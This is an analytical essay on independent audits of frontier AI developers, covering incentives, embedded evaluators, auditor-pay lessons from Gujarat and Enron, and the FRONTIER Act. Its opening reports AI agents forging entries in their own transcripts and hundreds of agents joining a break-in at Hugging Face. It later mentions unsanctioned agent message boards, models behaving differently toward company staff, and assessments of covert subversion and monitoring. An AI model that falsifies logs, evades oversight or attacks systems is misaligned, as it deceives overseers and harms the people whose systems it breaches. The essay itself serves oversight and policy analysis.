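At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word REAL, but the record shows SPOOFTEST instead. Wijk and colleagues found only forgeries that were small tests and easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler ones. Besides the familiar accounting risk that a manager might forge a document, an auditor of AI agents has to consider that the agents might have forged the log.

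The investigation left much unchecked. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, how the behaviour arose in training and the planned repairs. It also excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not confirm its claims.

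Three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though it had taken part in the attack. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the team sometimes caught late, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying but are not confident that they would have. Having another developer's model do some of the reading would have been an easy safeguard, if OpenAI had allowed it.

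The team took no payment, but OpenAI supplied computing worth about $400,000 at list prices and could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. The report marks one redaction, about how OpenAI trained and used the research model. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that such a report should not be called independent, because METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to get access again. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the questions the team was not allowed to ask than to its answers, many of which embarrassed OpenAI.

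On this evidence, the three could reasonably have attested that about 700 agents took part in the attack, but they had no basis for stating that OpenAI had since fixed the problem.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, a METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

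METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Lorica points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason for auditors to treat claims made in interviews as leads to check by measurement.

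METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details would help competitors go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

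Investors don't see a financial auditor's working papers either, but a public body can inspect the auditor's files, which gives investors some reason to trust the work they can't see. METR's readers have to rely on its reputation instead.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved what could go into a public one. METR assessed companies as a whole, independently of any product launch. This approach lets an auditor cover models that the public has never seen, but each company controls the disclosure of its own secrets.

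### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. He wrote that Anthropic would give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive material but not a finding that was merely unfavourable (Krywko). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

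The arrangement should help with the interviews, since an evaluator who works on site hears about problems that nobody writes down. It could also make the evaluator too friendly with the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Shorter postings and rotating staff would reduce this risk, but evaluators would gain less inside knowledge.

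Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who works from a company laptop may see how the model behaves towards company staff, not towards the public.

OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four assessors, on 16 November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms in the table come from Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcements at length; Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

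| Assessor | Subject | Time and access | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; public and unreleased models, training data, records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, trade secrets or feasibility |
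| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitors | Saved versions of the model, transcripts, monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning | OpenAI approves the embedded staff; no published results about internal-only models |
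| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's role looks closest to contract work, as Mowshowitz remarks, and its findings should probably count as OpenAI's own. The other three are real third-party assessments, but under restrictive terms. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

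Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This will discourage the employees an auditor most wants to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

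Another of Apollo's terms bars it from publishing what it learns from OpenAI employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The restriction slows the work, but it has the benefit of forcing OpenAI either to attest or to refuse knowing that Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Apollo plans to assess four claims that differ a lot in how fully anyone could attest to them. The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use concerns the past, so Apollo can check it to the extent that the logs cover that use. The claim that strong tests do not elicit subversion holds only for the tests and the effort that Apollo can describe. Whether training gave models an incentive to subvert is partly a matter of interpretation. The last claim, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion, is a prediction, so Apollo could refute it but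 not confirm it.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The public version will list what access Transluce requested and what OpenAI declined. The committee will therefore learn more than the public about the internal models, which no outsider can otherwise observe.

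Progress at Anthropic is harder to follow. METR's 11-week assessment there is the closest published example of deep access. But McCandlish said in November that it had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*), so it should not count as fulfilling the pledge.

### What developers have agreed to, and what a law can add

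OpenAI says its pilots also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of self-policing, including internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

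The accord is voluntary and names no auditor, standard or penalty. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's pilots satisfy it. That is probably right, but without a standard, almost any outside assessment would. An auditor checking a company's compliance could confirm that it has the internal controls, auditor and committee the accord calls for, but could say very little about whether they are any good.

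Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and adequate information security.

The Code lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation in two cases: if the model is similarly safe or safer than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is consistent with the competence principle, but it also gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly. The AI Office should ask which evaluators a developer approached and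 on what terms. Under the exception for similar models, the developer makes the comparison itself, at least at first.

In the United States, Illinois legislators wrote an audit duty into SB 315, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal duty to audit compliance. Every private assessment described above began with an invitation, which a statutory audit would not need. To be useful for the pathogen claim, the law would have to give auditors access to the test logs and the people who ran the tests, and cover the period before release as well as the finished product. If the law required a report but gave auditors no right of access, auditors would mostly review documents that the company selected.

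### Commercial firms and non-profits

METR and Transluce, both non-profits, are among the best-known specialists in drawing out and interpreting the behaviour of frontier models. Commercial accounting and security firms know less about models but more about sampling, keeping evidence and running the same procedure at many clients, which are the skills a compliance audit mostly requires. Chiodo's rule of thumb, as Krywko reports it, is that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, and few organisations of either type could manage that alone. For the pathogen claim, an accounting firm could check the release records while a specialist team re-runs the tests, with each signing for its own part.

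Neither commercial nor nonprofit status guarantees an auditor's independence. Commercial firms want their clients to hire them again. METR, a nonprofit, is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its assessments, but developers give it access and free computing, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering (NDTV). A developer could hurt it quite badly by withdrawing this support. Donors may also have views about AI, though they have less to gain than a client from a particular result.

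The non-profits' main weakness is scale. METR has roughly $71 million in funding commitments. Assuming that money is spread over five years, it would come to about $14 million a year, close to the budget of the US government's testing center. That is enough for serious investigations at a few companies but not for routine audits of a whole industry.

Apollo's pilot will take six people four months, or 24 person-months. At that rate, assessing five developers once a year would require ten full-time specialists for a single family of risks. Analysing incidents would add to that work. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro). If each needed as much computing to analyse as that one did, the computing would cost $32 million in total. Most were presumably much smaller, but even a tenth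 of that sum would be a lot for an evaluator that covers its own costs.

Compliance work should be the easiest to expand, because commercial firms can train existing auditors to follow a written framework. Investigations of agents' behaviour will probably depend on a few dozen people for some years.

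## Appointing and paying auditors

A law could require every frontier developer to undergo a compliance audit but let each one choose its auditor and negotiate the fee, as companies do with their accountants. The auditor's income would then depend on the company it was judging. Evidence from other industries suggests that this arrangement can ruin an audit even when the standard is clear and the auditor is competent.

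### A simple model of leniency

Suppose an auditor checks the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and finds that it can. The auditor may issue an adverse opinion or sign a favourable one anyway. The following model is only an illustration, and it treats the auditor as caring about nothing but money. Let

- V be the value of the client to the auditor,
- r the added chance that an adverse opinion loses the client,
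- q the chance that a false opinion is exposed, and
- L the auditor's loss if it is.

On average an honest opinion costs the auditor r × V and a false one costs q × L, so honesty pays when

q × L > r × V.

A client that pays $4 million a year for five years is worth $20 million. Suppose an adverse opinion raises the chance of losing that client by 0.5 (r), and a false opinion has a 0.1 chance of coming to light (q). The auditor's loss from exposure (L) must then exceed $100 million to outweigh the $10 million in fees it would expect to lose by issuing the adverse opinion. Many audit firms are not worth that much. A firm worth $30 million can't lose more than that, so q would have to be above one in three. If the client has no say in who audits it, r falls to zero and this reason for leniency disappears.

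The auditor could still save money by skipping the work. If a careful audit costs $500,000 more than a careless one, L has to exceed $5 million even with r at zero and q at 0.1. A good scheme therefore needs a way to catch careless auditors as well as to stop clients from picking lenient ones.

Both q and L may be low for frontier AI. A false opinion about pathogens might come to light only if another team repeated the tests, an employee spoke up or somebody misused the model. L may be low because penalties can be small. The policy analyst Keller Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000 (Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*). At a 10% chance of exposure, that fine would outweigh only $74,500 of expected lost business.

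### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to appoint and pay auditors comes from a two-year field experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and report it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

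The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new scheme with four parts:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had drawn at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
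4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

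The new scheme cut such false reports by about 80%, though auditors still put 39% of plants just below the particle limit when the backchecks found 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by honest firms volunteering for the scheme. The improvement also counts against a view Duflo and colleagues cite from psychology, that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot be impartial, because these auditors became much more accurate once they had a financial reason to be.

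Plants in the new scheme also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports led the worst polluters to clean up but gave the others little reason to. An honest audit of an AI developer would likewise change little if nobody acted on the findings.

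Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four parts contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the scheme got it at the same time. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, backchecks alone would be a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business.

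Gujarat later adopted much of the scheme. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development policy, the regulator's leadership approved random allocation, preset fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose them, and that industry pays the fixed fee. The reform is therefore feasible outside an experiment. The measured effects cover only two years, however, and Duflo and colleagues warn that they could fade if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

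### Three failures in which the client paid

| Case | Attested claim | Who paid | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Mortgage securities deserved AAA, the safest grade | The banks selling the securities | Agencies gave top grades to securities that rested on bad loans |
| Arthur Andersen and Enron | Enron's accounts gave a fair picture of its finances | Enron | Andersen approved accounts that hid debts and inflated profits |
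| TÜV Rheinland and PIP | A French company's breast implants and quality system met European rules | PIP, the manufacturer | TÜV missed that PIP was using unapproved industrial silicone |

Investors used to pay for credit ratings, but in 1970 the agencies began to charge the sellers of securities instead. A US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, concluded that accurate ratings of risky mortgage securities would have hurt the short-term profits of Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Scholl describes how a bank could take a deal to a more compliant agency if an analyst refused the top grade. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports the subcommittee's finding that both agencies knew of mounting defaults in 2006 but kept issuing good ratings for another six months. Starting in July 2007, they downgraded most of the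 AAA ratings to junk. Insurance Journal (2011) reported the subcommittee's view that the first mass downgrades may have done more than any other single event to trigger the crisis.

Some legal scholars attribute the failure more to sincere error, arguing that analysts had talked themselves into believing the securities were sound. That is probably part of the explanation. But Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which sincere error alone would not explain.

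Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for work other than auditing. In 2001 it removed a technical expert from the account after he objected to Enron's accounting and Enron complained. Enron restated several years of profits that autumn and went bankrupt in December. The following year, Andersen's clients left and it was convicted of obstructing justice for destroying documents. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but the firm had already collapsed.

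By the simple model, Andersen should have been honest, because Enron brought in less than 1% of its roughly $9 billion in worldwide revenue and the scandal destroyed the firm. But the partners who worked on Enron had far more to lose from offending it than Andersen as a whole did, because their careers depended on the account. Partners' pay and promotion therefore matter as well as the firm's finances. A large penalty may also be hard to repeat. Scholl points out that governments now avoid destroying big accounting firms because so few are left, and an AI audit market with two or three competent firms would have the same problem.

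PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to examine its implant design and quality system under European law. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Invoices might have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on signs of trouble. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

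PIP paid its certifier, TÜV, but having someone else pay might not have prevented the fraud. An auditor drawn by lot could also have announced its visits, read the same documents and missed the silicone. An auditor checking the pathogen claim would repeat TÜV's mistake if it read the developer's test reports but never re-ran a test, regardless of who paid it.

### A market with a handful of clients

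Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. Frontier AI has perhaps five to ten developers and fewer teams that could audit them in depth. An auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income when one leaves, so V is large relative to the size of the firm. Even METR, which takes no payment, depends on developers for access.

Random assignment also offers less protection when the pool of auditors is small. With three auditors, a developer has a one-in-three chance each year of drawing the same one again. Both sides know they will meet repeatedly, and the developer can still punish a strict auditor, for example by lobbying to have it removed from the pool. Random assignment then lowers r, but not to zero.

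Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in concentrated audit markets, because each auditor has more to lose. They add, citing recent American history, that concentration is not enough without oversight. Three firms dominated credit ratings, and concern for their reputations did not keep them honest.

Bad auditing would also be harder to detect statistically. In Gujarat, the cluster just below the limit stood out because there were so many readings. Ten audit reports a year would be too few to show such a pattern, even if half were false. But with so few audits, a second team could recheck part of each one, for example by re-running 20% of the biological tests, chosen after the first auditor has signed.

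Backchecks require a result that a second team can reproduce. Test scores, logs and release records usually meet this requirement, so backchecks suit compliance claims and many capability claims. They work poorly for adequacy claims, because a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward auditors for guessing how much risk that team considers acceptable.

Gujarat's auditors also spent about a day at a plant on each visit, whereas an AI auditor may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Changing auditors often would also expose a company's secrets to more outsiders.

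About three in ten plants submitted no audit report in a given year, with or without the new scheme. Changing how auditors are appointed does not affect a company that avoids the audit altogether, so companies need to face a penalty for skipping it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect in the model | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State appointment | Lowers r, because the client can't replace a strict auditor | The auditor may try to please the state instead |
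| Pooled levy | Lowers r, because the client can't cut or withhold the fee | Somebody has to set the fee, and may set it too low |
| Rotation | Lowers V, because the relationship has to end | The client may still choose the next auditor |
| Ban on other business | Lowers V | Access, free computing and future jobs can also create dependence |
| Protection for staff who speak to assessors | Raises q | The company also has real secrets to protect |

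If a state agency appoints auditors, they depend on the agency for work rather than on the developer. This is usually an improvement, but an agency that wants a model released quickly could keep choosing auditors known to be lenient. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms largely removes this influence, provided officials must give reasons for dropping a firm from the list.

Scholl objects that random assignment also removes the competition that is supposed to make private assessors improve their methods. If clients chose their assessors, he argues, the assessors would compete to be fast and cheap while doing the minimum. He concludes that such a market will never suit a government whose main goal is safety. Random assignment and competition do conflict, but auditors could still compete for assignments on accuracy. The researchers in Gujarat assigned plants to each audit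 firm in proportion to its capacity. An AI scheme could instead give more work to teams whose results held up in backchecks, and pay for developing new tests through separate grants.

A pooled levy would be cheap by the industry's standards. If five developers each needed two audits a year at $2 million apiece, the pool would need $20 million, or $4 million per developer. For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.01%. The law should set the levy by a published formula, so that no developer can bargain over it after a bad report. Auditors' fees should reflect the cost of the work, because in Gujarat's old audit market, where the price didn't cover the measurements, auditors often reported false readings.

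After the financial crisis, reformers proposed something similar for credit ratings. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only required a study, and regulators never set up the system. A paper from the think tank Demos quotes Senator Charles Schumer, who compared the agencies' business model to "allowing students to pay for their grades". The paper criticizes the leading proposals for adding disclosure and supervision while leaving that model unchanged.

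**Rotation** looks like a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit on auditing the same plant when more than a quarter of readings falsely showed compliance. An auditor about to leave one plant still wanted a reputation that would attract work from the next. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it. American rules require a new lead partner every five years, while the EU generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten, with extensions possible. For frontier AI, a term of two or three years that the developer can neither renew nor cut short would give the auditor time to learn the company.

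**A ban on other business** with audit clients would have removed more than half of what Enron paid its auditor, Andersen. An AI auditor should not help design safeguards it later checks, sell evaluation tools to the developer, or own shares in it. The same rule should limit any computing power the developer gives the auditor beyond what the audit needs. Barring the auditor's staff from working for the developer for a year after the audit would also help, though it might drive away some of the few people with the right skills.

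Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly observes that the White House accord does not specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter entry rules. The FRONTIER Act does contain conflict-of-interest rules for the assessors it would license.

For claims about severe risks, a sensible package would combine assignment by lot, a levy, fixed terms, backchecks and a ban on other business. This is close to what worked in Gujarat. Routine security audits against an established standard don't need all this, and the developer can still choose the auditor.

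### Staff who speak to assessors

Employees often know where an audit should look, and the chance that one of them will speak up is a large part of q. If fear of dismissal cut q from 0.1 to 0.05 in the earlier example, L would have to exceed $200 million instead of $100 million to keep the auditor honest. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is to protect both employees who speak up and a company's secrets.

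OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information published details of how OpenAI's new model Astra reasons, and OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. It suspected the three researchers of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages with him on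 Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its inquiry had found a breach that went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denied ever dismissing anyone, including the three, for raising safety concerns, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

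The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and that the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He also says the company had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt.

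Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

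All three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning readable so people could monitor it. Korbak believes this was why he lost his job. He had also complained internally that METR might not get enough access to investigate the break-in, while a vice president wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence and has published none of it. A developer has a legitimate interest in protecting the design of its models, and an employer often has good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public. But OpenAI would have the same reason to deny retaliation whether or not it occurred. Its remaining staff can't tell either, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment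 to safety* (2026) reports that the three also warned OpenAI's safety leaders of a chilling effect.

Their open letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi calls this request a key early test. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic's agreement with METR already includes such a rule. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees can follow that rule without guessing, but a company could abuse it by listing too many exceptions. The auditor should therefore see the list before work begins and publish at least its headings.

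Employees should speak to auditors through a channel that the auditor controls and records. Disappearing messages are a common security practice, but they can leave an innocent employee unable to prove what they said. If a company wants to dismiss someone who has recently spoken to an auditor, it should have to give written reasons to a neutral body that can examine confidential evidence. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to public authorities or to designated people inside the company, but it does not list private auditors as recipients. A federal audit law could protect reports to auditors and still let a company dismiss an employee who had leaked its designs.

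## Licensing and supervising private auditors

Assigning auditors by lot works only if someone has decided which firms are qualified and can remove any that prove unqualified. Several proposals give this job to a government agency, which would license and supervise private auditors. These proposals draw on the theory of regulatory markets.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory of licensing private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) and have since updated it. They think legislators are too slow and know too little to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves have a conflict of interest. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every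 AI company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. A regulator can lose its licence if its clients miss the government's targets.

The scheme needs outcomes that happen often enough to measure. A government could judge a private regulator of self-driving cars by crashes per million miles, and would know within months if its methods were poor. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the government allows each developer a 0.02% yearly chance of causing a pandemic, and a careless private regulator lets five developers each run ten times that risk. There would still be about a 90% chance that none of them caused a pandemic in ten years, so the government would probably see no sign in the regulator's record that it had been careless.

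For catastrophic risks, the government therefore has to judge private regulators by their methods and conduct. This requires technical knowledge, which the government was already short of.

Fathom, a US non-profit, promotes a version of the theory under the name "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard should be three separate entities. Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Fathom's version has weaker enforcement than the original. Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose real penalties on a developer, whereas Fathom's assessors could punish a client only by giving up its fees.

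### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed licensing scheme for frontier AI is in the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Two higher tiers depend on money, totaled over the previous 36 months for the developer and its affiliated companies.

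| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Required assessment | Compliance audit every year | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment of adequacy with a report at least every six months |
| Assessor | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |

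A developer has to pass both money thresholds to enter a tier. A company that spent $20 billion on training but had sold almost nothing would be in neither tier, however dangerous its models were. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could not close this gap because the official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage leads, supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

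The compliance auditor would need experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer would choose and pay the auditor but could not make the fee depend on the findings. It could still hire a different auditor the following year. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer could require the auditor to read the records on its premises and could restrict note-taking. The lead auditor would sign the report, and the developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

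No agency would license these compliance auditors or inspect their work, so they would be almost unsupervised, even though a good auditor can check compliance. The bill instead supervises those who assess adequacy, which nobody can yet do competently. The reverse would be better, and an agency could start by licensing compliance auditors, whose files its inspectors could judge.

The drafting also leaves some doubt about whether the Under Secretary would see the unredacted compliance report. One clause provides for the redacted report, while another appears to require an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts. A supervisor needs the unredacted version, because the redactions could hide the weakest part of the audit.

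### Getting and losing an IVO licence

A firm that wanted to become an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would have to cover:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods for judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate;
- the procedure for prescribing repairs and checking that the developer makes them;
- how the methods will keep up with changes in the technology;
- any subcontractors;
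- the qualifications of the people who will do the work.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. The bill leaves their membership to later regulations, which will need strict rules on conflicts of interest because many available experts work for developers or likely applicants.

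The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of six grounds. The right-hand column is an estimate of what an agency would need in order to establish each one.

| Ground for revocation | What the agency needs |
| --- | --- |
| The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Access to the IVO's records and staff |
| The IVO departs from its plan so far that its work suffers | Inspection of its files |
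| A change compromises its independence from the industry | Information on its owners, funding and staff |
| Models it verified do not achieve acceptable mitigation | Its own judgment of adequacy |
| New technology has made its methods obsolete | Technical staff who follow the field closely |
| It fails in its other duties under the bill | Mostly the IVO's reports and their dates |

An IVO could defend itself on the fourth ground by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer didn't make. This defense gives an IVO a good reason to report weaknesses even if the client would prefer silence. It could also lead a cautious IVO to list every conceivable weakness, so that readers can't tell which ones matter.

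The bill would shield an IVO from most lawsuits, so its main worry would be losing its licence. But the bill sets fines only for developers. The regulations could prescribe corrective action for an IVO, but without fines the Under Secretary would have few options between issuing a warning and closing down the firm's business.

The timing of the duty to hire an IVO makes revocation harder still. The duty begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. If nobody qualifies, no developer has to hire an assessor, which fits the competence principle. But a single licence is enough to trigger the duty for every very large developer, and they might all hire the same firm. The Under Secretary would then find it hard to revoke that firm's licence, because its clients would have no lawful alternative.

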